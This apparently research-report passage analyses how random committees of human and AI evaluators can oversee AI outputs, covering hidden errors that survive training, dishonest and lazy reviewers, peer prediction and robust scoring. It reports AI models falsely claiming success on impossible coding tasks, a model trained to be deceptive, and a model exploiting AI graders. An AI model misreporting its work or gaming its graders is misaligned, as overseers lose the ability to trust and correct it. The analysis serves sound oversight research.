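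The sampling guarantee depends only on the draw, so it is the same whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote the code change, but the evaluators may not be equally competent at judging both. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers will find errors in AI-generated research harder to catch than those in human research. The paper is about using AI agents to study whether future AI systems are safe, but part of its argument applies to any output from a model trained to win approval.

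Training on human feedback rewards outputs that look correct to human judges. The model learns to avoid mistakes that the judges can recognise, but the feedback does not discourage mistakes that they consistently overlook. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers miss.

Suppose that before training, 10 of every 100 outputs have a visible fault, which each evaluator catches 90% of the time, and 2 have a hidden fault, which each evaluator catches 10% of the time. Training then removes 9 of the 10 visible faults and neither of the hidden ones. Faulty outputs fall from 12 to 3, but the average chance that an evaluator catches a fault also falls, from 77% to 37%. A large committee would have caught 10 of the 12 faulty outputs before training, but it catches only 1 of the remaining 3.

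In this example the company is no worse off, since two faulty outputs get through either way. Selection alone makes the surviving errors harder to find but not more numerous. The danger is greater if training also teaches the model to make weak work look convincing, because that hides faults that would otherwise be visible. Bowkis and colleagues think AI research might contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research, but they do not show that it does.

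The example does show why an old measurement of competence can mislead. A company that tested its evaluators on the earlier outputs would expect each of them to catch 77% of faulty changes. It needs to test them again on outputs from the model it now uses, and to identify the faults in those outputs by some means other than the evaluators' votes.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect the errors to be hard to catch. Agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent that designs a test for deceptive behaviour might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Future research may also rely on arguments that people cannot follow, and a large volume of work puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

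Outputs may also share errors, which is a separate problem from judges sharing errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, the probability that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is at least 10%. A committee that checks the papers one at a time may approve each for good reasons and never examine how much they support one another.

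The argument is conceptual and limited to tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers' blind spots matter less where a test suite or a proof checker can detect the error. Human authors also write to satisfy reviewers, so the difference between human and AI work is one of degree. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misrepresent their work; for instance, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. But they add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the evidence does not show that errors have already become concentrated where reviewers miss them. A direct test would compare how often the same evaluators catch equally serious faults in human and AI work, before and after training.

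The errors that survive training are the ones its graders miss, so if the graders were AI models, people may catch some of those errors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that a mixed team may be harder to exploit than people or models alone, because the two groups may not share the same weaknesses.

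This is a better reason to include both humans and AI models than the extra votes. To benefit from it, a company should keep some evaluators whose judgements are never used to train the model they check. These evaluators offer less protection if they resemble the judges used in training, and AI models are often similar even when they come from different companies.

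## Dishonest and careless committee members

Some evaluators don't try to reach the right verdict. They may have taken money to approve a change, or may approve everything to avoid reading it. The sampling guarantees still hold for a pool with such members, but the pool verdict includes their votes.

### How often dishonest members win a majority

Suppose 300 evaluators in a pool of 1,000 are dishonest and all vote together for the wrong verdict. The dishonest share, α, is 0.30. The hypergeometric law gives the chance that they make up most of a random committee of n members. Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, propose random juries to settle disputes about factual claims online. They use Hoeffding's inequality to show that, if α is below one half,

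P(dishonest majority) ≤ exp(−2n(½ − α)²)

| Committee size | Exact chance of a dishonest majority | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7.7% | 41% |
| 51 | 0.10% | 1.7% |
| 101 | 0.0004% | 0.03% |

Each added member multiplies the bound by the same factor, about 0.92 when α = 0.30. The chance also depends heavily on α. For a committee of 21, the exact figures of Barbosa and colleagues give about one in a million when 10% of the pool is dishonest, one in 1,000 at 20%, and one in 38 at 30%. (To keep the risk below one in 1,000 at 20%, their summary recommends 31 members, more than these figures require.)

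These figures assume that the dishonest members are in place before the draw and can't influence it. An attacker who learns who is on a committee of 51 needs to bribe only 26 of them, so the company should keep the names secret until the votes are in. Barbosa and colleagues also want jurors to prove their identity, because someone who joins the pool under many names raises α. With AI evaluators, α can jump. If 300 of the 1,000 evaluators are runs of one model, tampering with that model compromises all 300.

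Larger committees also need a larger pool of jurors. Barbosa and colleagues estimate that Twitter/X, with about 104,000 disputes an hour, would need 547,000 jurors if 21 jurors spent half an hour on each case and each juror worked two hours a day. But they divide hourly demand by daily supply, so the correct figure is 24 times higher, about 13 million. Having to admit so many people will make it harder for a platform to keep dishonest ones out.

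### How a dishonest minority changes close verdicts

Dishonest members can get a faulty change accepted without a majority on the committee if some honest members miss the fault. Suppose 490 of the 700 honest evaluators would reject a faulty change and the other 210 would approve it. With the 300 dishonest evaluators, 510 of the 1,000 people in the pool would approve it. A committee of 51 drawn from this pool accepts the change about 56% of the time, although dishonest members form a majority only once in 1,000 draws. A larger committee from the same pool would be even more likely to accept it. A committee of 51 drawn only from the honest evaluators would accept it about once in 1,000 draws.

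Lago and colleagues give the general condition. Let honest members support the right verdict with probability ½ + m, where m is now the margin among honest members only. ("Right" here means the verdict that most honest members favour, which may still be mistaken.) Dishonest members never support it, so a randomly drawn evaluator does so with probability

(1 − α)(½ + m)

Even an unlimited committee reaches the right verdict only if this exceeds one half, which requires

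m > α / (2(1 − α))

At α = 0.20, m must be above 0.125, so more than 62.5% of honest members have to support the right verdict.

When support is above this limit, a large enough committee still works, but it may need many more evaluators than if everyone were honest. If 70% of honest members support the right verdict and nobody is dishonest, 31 evaluators keep the error below 1%. With α = 0.20, support in the whole pool drops to 56%, and keeping the error below 1% takes about 370 evaluators.

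An attacker who can choose which members to corrupt does more damage than one who corrupts members at random. Suppose 650 members of an honest pool of 1,000 would support the right verdict. If the attacker corrupts 200 members at random, about 70 of them would have voted wrongly anyway, so about 520 supporters remain. If all 200 are supporters, only 450 remain and the verdict changes. When the attacker targets supporters, support falls from ½ + m to ½ + m − α, so even a committee of unlimited size needs m > α.

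| Dishonest share α | Margin needed if dishonest members are a random part of the pool | Margin needed if they replace supporters of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.214 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.40 |

Therefore, no single percentage of dishonest members is safe for every output. Lago and colleagues applied the stronger model to their pilot, in which a committee of seven reliably matched the full list of 40 votes in 47 of the 50 cases. That number fell to 46 when they reversed two votes per case in the most damaging direction, and to 44 when they reversed four. But few of these cases were close, and an attacker would prefer close ones.

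Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for dishonest members to pass a faulty change, but it also lets fewer of them block a good one. Under a two-thirds rule, the 510 approvals no longer pass the faulty change. But the same 300 dishonest members could now block a good change that 95% of honest members approve, because its 665 approvals out of 1,000 fall just short of two-thirds.

### Averages and medians of scores

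A few extreme scores can distort the mean. Suppose 15 evaluators rate the risk of a change from 0 to 10. Ten honest evaluators give it an 8, and five dishonest ones give it a 0. The mean is 5.3, but the median is still 8.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses this problem for panels of AI judges. In its model, a judge gives a reliable score with probability 1 − α and an arbitrary score with probability α, whether through malfunction or dishonesty. Statisticians call this Huber contamination. If the arbitrary scores average μ and the true score is y, the committee's mean is off by α(μ − y) on average. Adding judges does not reduce this bias, because the expression does not include the committee's size.

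Acharya and colleagues describe the bias as unbounded because their model puts no limit on μ. In practice, a company can discard any score outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the bias is then at most 10α, so it can still reach 2 points if a fifth of the scores are bad.

The RoPoLL method replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. If each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. The two differ when each judge rates several qualities, such as correctness and clarity, so that each judge's ratings form a point in space. Each point pulls the geometric median towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. A minority of extreme points therefore can't move it arbitrarily far, but half the panel can. Majority voting already has this protection, since the majority verdict is the median of the yes/no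 votes.

To find the geometric median, a program starts with the mean as its estimate. It weights each judge by one divided by that judge's distance from the estimate, takes the weighted mean as the new estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

The proof assumes that reliable judges are right on average, that their errors are rarely very large, that the judges err independently, and that α is below one half. For any allowance β between 0 and ½ − α, the geometric median is then within

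ρ(1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β)

of the true scores, with probability at least 1 − exp(−nβ²/2). The radius ρ depends mainly on how noisy the reliable judges are and how many qualities they rate. It does not shrink as the committee grows, so extra judges make the guarantee more likely to hold but no tighter.

This theorem guarantees very little for small committees. With three judges, the guaranteed probability never exceeds 31%, even if no score is bad. With β = 0.10, it takes more than 900 judges to reach 99%. Acharya and colleagues also prove a version for correlated judges, but acknowledge that its probability guarantee is uninformative for committees of three.

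The experiments mostly used committees of three, so they are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models and corrupted some of them. On HelpSteer 2, where people had rated answers on five qualities from 0 to 4, they replaced 40% of the scores with values mostly far outside that scale. The typical error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, both too large to be usable. At that rate of corruption, at least two of the three judges are corrupt in 35% of cases. Discarding scores outside the scale would have removed much of the problem.

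A more informative test replaced each corrupted rating with the lowest or highest value, chosen at random. With 30% of the judges' scores corrupted this way, the error was 1.18 for the geometric median and about 1.45 for the mean of the same three judges. When the bad scores were all zeros, or mirror images of the true scores, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.3. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's.

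The geometric median therefore protects against judge failures with little downside, but how much it helps depends on how often judges fail. In ordinary use, the judges returned unreadable answers on 0.6% of HelpSteer 2 items on average, while the smallest judge did so on 33% of items in another dataset. Like the ordinary median, the geometric median does not correct a mistake that most judges share.

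### Why careful checking may not pay

Careless evaluators are a different problem. Checking takes effort, and the company can't easily tell whether an evaluator has made that effort. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) studies the verifier's dilemma. If a checking system works, nobody has a reason to submit faulty work. But if no work is faulty, an evaluator does best to approve everything without looking, and once all evaluators do that, faulty work gets through.

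Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can create a stable state in which submitters and evaluators are all honest all the time if evaluators report only success or failure, honest work always passes inspection, and inspection costs something. When all the work is honest, a careful evaluator always reports success, so a lazy one can report success without inspecting, collect the same payment and save the cost of inspection.

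Fines do not solve the problem of carelessness. Suppose a careful review takes $50 worth of an engineer's time and finds every fault, and the company fines anyone who approved a change that later turns out to be faulty. If one change in 100 is faulty, careful work pays only if the fine is above $5,000. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the fine has to exceed $50,000, so checking becomes harder to justify as submissions improve.

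The company can instead plant known faults. If it adds one to 5% of the changes, a fine of just over $1,000 is enough. This works when somebody trustworthy knows where the faults are and can check the evaluators' reports against them. It is harder in a network that has no such person, which is the setting Zhao and colleagues consider.

### Paying for agreement with the majority

A company that has no correct answers to check evaluators against might pay them for agreeing with the majority. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, and evaluators who read carefully are right 90% of the time, independently of one another. The majority of a large committee of careful evaluators will nearly always be right, so a careful evaluator will agree with it on about 90% of changes. Someone who approves everything unread will agree with it on about 95%, and so earn more for less effort.

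In *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, Chen and Golab (2026) ask whether a better balance of rewards and penalties can fix this. In their basic scheme, evaluators who match the majority split a fixed reward, and the others split a fixed penalty. Guessers all give whichever answer was more likely beforehand.

Changing the ratio of reward to penalty sometimes makes careful work worthwhile. In one example, four of ten evaluators guess and the others are wrong 10% of the time. The default ratio fails, but another works. No ratio works in a harder example, where five of 11 evaluators guess, the careful ones are wrong 45% of the time, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. The five guessers all give the same verdict, so they need only one of the six careful evaluators to agree with them to form a majority. They match the majority 98% of the time,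 compared with 52% for a careful evaluator. A larger reward therefore favours the guessers, and a smaller one doesn't make up for the effort of careful work.

Chen and Golab assume that fewer than half of the evaluators guess, but they do not rule out the case where everyone does. If everyone guesses, they all give the same answer, match the majority and share the reward without any effort. No evaluator then has a reason to start reading the changes, because that would take effort and they would sometimes be penalized for disagreeing with the majority.

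### Paying for information about other reports

*Peer prediction* pays an evaluator according to how much their report helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the payment

log P(other's report, given yours) − log P(other's report)

A third party, which they call the expert, supplies the two probabilities.

Take two careful evaluators from the example above. Each approves 86% of changes. Both approve 77% of the time, both reject 5% of the time, and they disagree on the remaining 18%. If you approve, the chance that the other also approves is 0.77/0.86, or 0.895, instead of 0.86. When both approve, you therefore earn ln(0.895/0.86), or about 0.04 units. At $2,000 per unit, the payments are:

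| Your report | Other approves | Other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $81 | −$582 |
| Reject | −$582 | $1,873 |

Agreeing on a rejection pays far more than agreeing on an approval because rejections are rare and hard to predict. If the other evaluator is careful, a careful evaluator earns $51 per change on average, just above the $50 cost of a review, while always approving loses $12 and always rejecting loses $238. An evaluator who finds a fault expects the other to approve the change 64% of the time, but still earns $295 on average by reporting the fault and loses $156 by hiding it.

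An evaluator whose colleague is honest therefore does best by reporting honestly too. Qiu and colleagues, crediting Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), state this result for any number of evaluators who start with the same beliefs about how their reports are related. Everyone reporting honestly is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward.

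But other equilibria remain. If both evaluators always approve, the expert can predict every report with certainty, and the payment is zero. Careful reviews would earn them $51, but always approving takes no work, so they are only about $1 worse off. If a review cost $52, they would be better off always approving. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it omits the cost of effort. The two could also swap the meanings of "approve" and "reject". Their reports would then predict each other as well as honest ones do, and earn the same payment.

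The company makes things worse if it keeps using the table above when behaviour changes. Two evaluators who reject everything would then each collect $1,873 per change, and neither would gain by being the only one to stop.

Peer prediction also rewards members for agreeing with what their colleagues will report, which may differ from the facts. An engineer who spots the 29 February fault and knows that 90% of colleagues miss it expects to lose about $340 by rejecting the change and to gain about $14 by approving it.

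As faults become rarer, the average payment for careful work shrinks towards zero, and the verifier's dilemma returns. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with planted items, called flags, so that evaluators always have something to find. They choose a payment for each pair of reports by solving linear inequalities. These require that careful, honest work earns more than it costs and that every lazy or dishonest strategy loses money, if the other evaluator is honest.

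They prove that such payments exist for two evaluators under two conditions. Each possible finding must give distinct information about what the other evaluator will find (formally, the matrix of these predictions must be invertible), and nobody may mistake sound work for cheating. The proof therefore does not cover human code reviewers, who sometimes reject good code. The flags can also add a lot of work. In a numerical example about verifying the training of an AI model, half of all stages have a flag.

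With more evaluators, each receives the average of their payments against all the others. Honest work gains at least a certain amount, and every other strategy loses at least that amount. The number of dishonest members the scheme tolerates depends on this amount. If it is a tenth of the largest payment, the guarantee for a committee of 101 holds with up to five dishonest members. Incentives to be honest may therefore fail well before there are enough dishonest members to control the vote.

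Evaluators who share their findings can still profit, because one can do the work while the others copy the report. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the payments favour agreement, a group that pools its findings earns at least as much by submitting one common report, even when its members found different things. This is less harmful than everyone guessing, because at least one member has checked the output, but several votes may provide only as much information as one.

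### Peer prediction with language models

For an AI model, the payment becomes a score that developers can use as a reward in training. Qiu and colleagues tested this on questions from 85 domains, with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. This restored most of the truthfulness the larger model had lost. Rewards from an AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

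Qiu and colleagues also compared AI judges with peer prediction as ways to tell honest models from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened.

This is encouraging for committees that check work beyond their own ability, because the expert did not need to know the right answers. But the models in these experiments answered questions themselves, and voting on someone else's work may be different.

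The theory also requires far more participants than the four in the training experiment, which were all copies of the same model. For participants who start from different beliefs, Qiu and colleagues prove only that honesty is approximately the best strategy in large groups. Suppose there are two possible answers, the theorem's two measures of how much beliefs vary add up to 2, and nobody may gain more than 0.1 units by being dishonest. The formula then requires about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability.

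## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

No published theorem appears to cover the whole scheme, in which a random committee of people and AI models judges an output, a tolerance sets close cases aside, and the guarantee improves as the committee grows. Condorcet's jury theorem covers large committees but has no tolerance, and the banded test for claimed averages has a tolerance but only one auditor. Part of the gap is a recognised open problem. A classical result about computer networks requires that fewer than a third of the members be dishonest. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of what should replace this limit when the members are AI models that also make honest mistakes.

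### The closest theorem

TRUST, an auditing network proposed by Huang and colleagues, divides a model's reasoning into segments, and a committee of programs, AI models or people judges each segment. Its main theorem assumes fixed error rates of zero for programs, about 5% for AI models and about 30% for honest people. It also assumes that up to 10% of the people are dishonest and always vote wrongly. A committee succeeds if about two-thirds of its members vote correctly, and the reasoning passes if enough committees succeed.

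Under the safety part of the theorem, the chance that sound reasoning fails the audit in a given period stays below a chosen target if the expected number of successful committees (weighted by type) is far enough above the pass mark. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the weighted total. The financial part gives conditions under which honest evaluators almost certainly make money over time and dishonest ones almost certainly lose it.

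These results require independent votes, known error rates that are the same for every output, and no dishonest AI models. They include no tolerance band. The safety part limits how often sound reasoning fails but not how often faulty reasoning passes. TRUST also pays evaluators for agreeing with the consensus, and the proof assumes that agreeing is the same as being right.

The paper also contains two mistakes. Its main example requires four of five people to vote correctly and gives the chance of this as 0.847. But a randomly chosen person is honest and right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the paper's formula gives 0.39. Adding people eventually lowers the chance that enough of them vote correctly, because 0.63 is below the required share of 0.66.

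The other mistake is in the safety condition, which uses the variance of the total where Hoeffding's inequality requires the sum of the squared weights. With many equally weighted segments, a system that just met the condition for a 0.1% failure rate could fail about 3% of the time. An earlier proposition in the same paper uses the right quantity, so the mistake is easy to fix, but the system then needs a larger safety margin.

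### What the separate results prove together

A company can prove more by combining simpler results. Three conclusions follow if the committee is drawn at random from a list of settled votes and the threshold is one half, with a tolerance band of width ε on each side.

- **Agreement:** the chance that the committee gives a firm verdict against the pool is at most exp(−2nε²).
- **Decisiveness:** if the pool share is at least 2ε from the threshold, the committee gives a firm verdict that matches the pool with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nε²).
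- **Correctness:** the pool verdict is correct if more than half of the pool, including any dishonest members, votes correctly on this output.

Agreement and decisiveness both follow from Hoeffding's inequality, and the probability of each approaches 1 as the committee grows. The condition for correctness does not depend on the committee size n, so a larger committee can't help to meet it.

The conclusions rest on six premises, which differ in how far a company can secure or check them.

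| Premise | Status | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | secured by design | a count that represents only the people and models who voted |
| Private votes | secured by design | a verdict that may depend on whoever voted first |
| Sufficient margin | testable from the votes | no firm verdict, unless the company polls the whole list |
| Competence on this output | assumed, and testable only on other outputs | a reproducible verdict that may be wrong |
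| Limited dependence | partly secured by design, partly testable | agreement with a fixed list, but not with a population of fresh runs |
| Limited dishonesty | mostly assumed | the verdict of the pool with its dishonest members included |

Xu and Ounis prove that if at most f voters are faulty and the winning verdict leads by more than f votes, it is also the most common verdict among the honest voters. This is because removing the faulty votes can reduce the lead by at most f. If up to 3 of 15 evaluators are faulty, for example, the honest ones must favour the winner of a 10–5 vote but may be split 6–6 after a 9–6 vote. The result doesn't depend on probability or a random draw, but it applies only to the evaluators who voted, not to the pool they came from.

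Sealed votes prevent committee members from copying each other. Suppose 70% of a pool would approve an output. A committee of 15 that decides by majority rejects the output 5% of the time if its members vote independently. If they vote aloud and everyone copies the first speaker, it rejects the output 30% of the time, as a single evaluator would.

**Sufficient margin.** The votes on an output are direct evidence of its margin. If 170 of 231 evaluators approve, the share of the pool that would approve is very unlikely to be below 0.63, because such a pool would produce at least that many approvals less than 1% of the time.

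The votes alone cannot show whether the pool is competent. A change with the 29 February fault gets the same 90% approval as a good change that 90% of the pool judges correctly, so no statistical test on the votes can tell the two apart.

A company can test competence on outputs whose faults it knows. If committees reach the correct verdict on all of 299 randomly chosen outputs, the company can be 95% confident that they are wrong on at most 1% of outputs of that kind. But this is an average, and it doesn't identify which outputs they get wrong. Schuh separates honesty from competence for this reason. An honest juror votes for what they believe, which may be wrong. Schuh's proposed court can require jurors to hold credentials, but Schuh adds that "no mechanism whatsoever creates competence".

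**Limited dependence.** Votes need to be independent only if the company uses fresh AI runs. It can look for signs of dependence by repeating the vote on different days. If the vote shares vary much more than they would under random draws, a common event may be affecting whole committees at once.

**Limited dishonesty.** The bound on dishonest majorities from Barbosa and colleagues takes the share of dishonest evaluators as given. Good past behaviour doesn't establish that share for the next vote. Planted faults can expose evaluators who never read the outputs, but a bribed evaluator can work carefully for years and cheat only on the output that matters.

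Some designs try to enforce honesty by penalizing scores outside a tolerance. In *PolyLink* (2025), a network that runs AI models on many people's computers, an elected committee scores a model's quality. Any member whose score is too far from the median loses part of a deposit. This discourages wild scores but also punishes a member who notices a fault that most of the others missed.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a method that combines several models and produces outputs that they have in common. If their possible outputs don't overlap, the method abstains instead of risking an unsafe answer. It still assumes an honest majority, meaning that an adversary may control some of the models as long as most are good.

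### A certificate for reproducible verdicts

The formulas for agreement and decisiveness apply to one output at a time. A company that expects thousands of outputs may want to know how many of them a committee can judge reproducibly. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, by Lago and colleagues at GenLayer Labs, provides a certificate for this with two tolerances. The first, δ, is the permitted chance that a fresh committee contradicts the pool on a given output. The second, β, is the share of outputs for which that chance may exceed δ.

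The company first fixes both tolerances and a list of possible committee sizes. It then proceeds as follows.

1. It draws a random sample of outputs and a random sample of evaluators, and has every evaluator vote on every output. The votes form a table, or matrix, with a row for each evaluator and a column for each output.
2. For each output, it calculates a confidence interval for the pool share.
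3. It certifies an output for committee size n if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold and a committee of n would contradict the pool with probability at most δ even at the end of the interval nearest the threshold.
4. From the number of certified outputs in the sample, it calculates a lower limit on the share of all outputs that would be certified. It then subtracts an allowance ξ for intervals that missed the true pool share.

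Theorem 2.1 states that, with a chosen confidence, the true share of reproducible outputs is at least this final figure simultaneously for every committee size on the list. The company can therefore pick a committee size after seeing the results. A committee meets both tolerances if its figure is at least 1 − β.

With the settings from the paper's pilot, a confidence of 95% and ξ = 0.05, the proof splits the permitted 5% chance of failure equally between the sample of evaluators and the sample of outputs. Each output's interval is wide enough to miss the true pool share with probability at most 0.125%, so on average at most 0.125% of all outputs have an interval that misses. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, the chance that more than 5% of outputs have such an interval is at most 0.125%/5%, or 2.5%.

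With the evaluators fixed, the outputs are independent draws, so an exact binomial calculation gives the lower limit in step 4. The remaining 2.5% is divided among the listed committee sizes. An output with a correct interval receives a certificate only if it deserves one, so subtracting 5 percentage points covers the worst case.

The proof allows an evaluator's votes on different outputs to depend on each other in any way. This is useful when the evaluators are AI models, which may repeat a mistake across many outputs. But the evaluators must be independent draws from the declared population, so the theorem doesn't cover a provider's outage that affects many of them.

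Lago and colleagues tested their implementation on simulated populations whose true figure they knew. In 8,000 experiments, the certified figure never exceeded the true one. The theorem allows a small share of failures, so finding none suggests that the method is conservative.

That caution makes the certificate hard to obtain. In the simulations, committees could judge 70% of outputs reproducibly, and the certificate only had to establish that they could judge at least 60%. The table shows how often it did.

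| Outputs × evaluators | Votes | Success, independent columns | Success, strongly dependent columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1,500 | 750,000 | 0% | 10% |
| 2,000 × 3,000 | 6,000,000 | 96% | 95% |

At half an hour per review, six million human votes would take three million hours, so a calibration of this size is realistic only with AI evaluators. A population that comfortably met the target usually couldn't be certified with three-quarters of a million votes, so failure to certify doesn't show that verdicts are unstable.

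The required number of outputs also depends on how the company calculates the lower limit. With eight committee sizes, β = 0.10 and ξ = 0.025, a simple calculation based on Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 513 outputs, even if all of them are certified. The exact binomial calculation needs only 74 under the same conditions.

Meeting the target is also a weak guarantee at the values used in the simulations, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.40. Lago and colleagues prove that a new committee judging a new output then has a chance of at most δ + (1 − δ)β, or 43%, of contradicting the pool. The limit falls to 23% for an odd-sized committee that decides by majority, because such a committee never contradicts the pool more than half the time. A company that wants a useful guarantee for every output has to choose a much smaller β.

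The pilot was far smaller, with 40 AI runs and 50 cases. Because the cases were hand-picked, the figures here only illustrate how the calculation works. Of the 50 cases, 46 passed the test in step 3 when committees had 47 members. If the cases had been a random sample, the exact lower limit would have been 0.74, and the certified share 0.69 after the allowance. Only 44 cases passed when committees had 23 members, and the certified share would have been 0.64.

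A successful certificate establishes reproducibility, not truth, so an output that 95% of the pool misjudges in the same way still counts as a success. Lago and colleagues also warn that their results are not a security guarantee for the network GenLayer Labs builds, which draws evaluators in proportion to their financial stake and can use the same evaluator more than once.

### Limiting false acceptance one check at a time

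*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) has a theorem that deals directly with truth, but for one human judge instead of a committee. The judge questions an AI model about a fixed claim. In the main example, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The judge is the conference organiser, who lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records.

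If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement on the list fails. With J requirements, a correct check therefore finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. Let f be the largest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, which here is 1 − 1/J. Let c be the smallest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes an actual check with probability at most

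g = 1 − c(1 − f)

The organiser keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/g, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, or rejects it if the permitted number of checks runs out first.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to mislead the organiser. A false claim passes each check with probability at most g, so its score can't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, as with the gambler who bets on votes.

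A second theorem covers true claims. Let a be the smallest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer in a round. If passing k checks is enough for a claim to be accepted, the procedure accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)^k. Extra checks therefore protect better against false claims but also create more opportunities to reject a true one by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' best example is checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. They assume the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the person performs each check correctly about 99.1% of the time. Five checks then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. They assume that a person who spends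 the same total effort recalculating the product gets it right 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong one.

The comparison depends entirely on those assumed reliabilities. If recalculating the product is half as demanding as they assumed, recalculation also meets their targets of 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. They have not tested the procedure on people.

Random checks work less well in the schedule example. With 100 requirements, c = 0.90 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes is also negligible, because 0.90 to the power of 332 is less than one in a trillion. Random checks are worthwhile when each one has a good chance of exposing an error, as in the matrix example, and when people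 rarely make mistakes in doing them.

A committee could help meet that last condition. If five people each perform a check correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time, which is about the reliability assumed in the matrix example. Five checks would then require 25 human judgments. But c has to hold even when the model is trying to mislead, and a confusing presentation could mislead all five people at once.

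Unlike a committee, this approach doesn't require a competent majority or independent rounds. But somebody must design checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim and show that people can perform them reliably after any possible conversation. An average success rate in a trial isn't enough, because the model may steer the conversation towards the cases that people find hardest. Zhang and colleagues also exclude from the theorem contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input, such as a claim that the refund code is always right.

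Questioning a model without such checks offers no comparable protection. Zhang and colleagues report conversations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On GPQA, Haiku accepted without revision 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones.

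### Can anyone measure how often people are wrong?

When a question has no complete list of requirements, human judgement has to supply the answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a weaker assumption than full trust, namely that people may be wrong on a small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones. Irving calls this fraction ε, but this report calls it φ because it uses ε for the tolerance on vote shares.

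The proposal modifies a debate between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob tries to refute it, and some steps of the argument depend on human answers to smaller questions. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that selects at most a fraction φ of all questions. Whenever a selected question comes up, Bob can replace the human answer with any other.

Alice can then win only with an argument that survives the worst possible set of errors of that size. If real humans err on no more than a fraction φ of the questions, Bob can already simulate those errors, so they can't make a false statement win. Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is less clear what happens under realistic limits.

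The fraction also has to refer to some collection of questions. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally receive, debaters could still steer the argument so that most of the questions they ask fall within that 1%. Researchers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they may not know what the normal collection looks like. For either collection, it remains an assumption that people are wrong on at most φ of the questions.

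Irving wants assumptions about people to be verifiable by experiment. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objects that φ doesn't meet this standard, because many of the questions have no known right answers to compare the human answers with.

Dai also doubts that many true statements have arguments robust enough to win. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops, and a source always answers such questions correctly. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all answers about all programs, so Bob can rewrite all of them. He then wins unless Alice can prove the result without help. Dai is unsure how closely this resembles questions people would ask in practice.

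Irving replies with two ways to set φ. The first is to put more effort into answering some of the questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and to compare their answers with the ordinary ones. This requires knowing the collection of questions, which Irving concedes is hard. The second, which Irving admits "isn't amazing", is to raise φ until the debate stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little. Irving doesn't address the example about computer programs.

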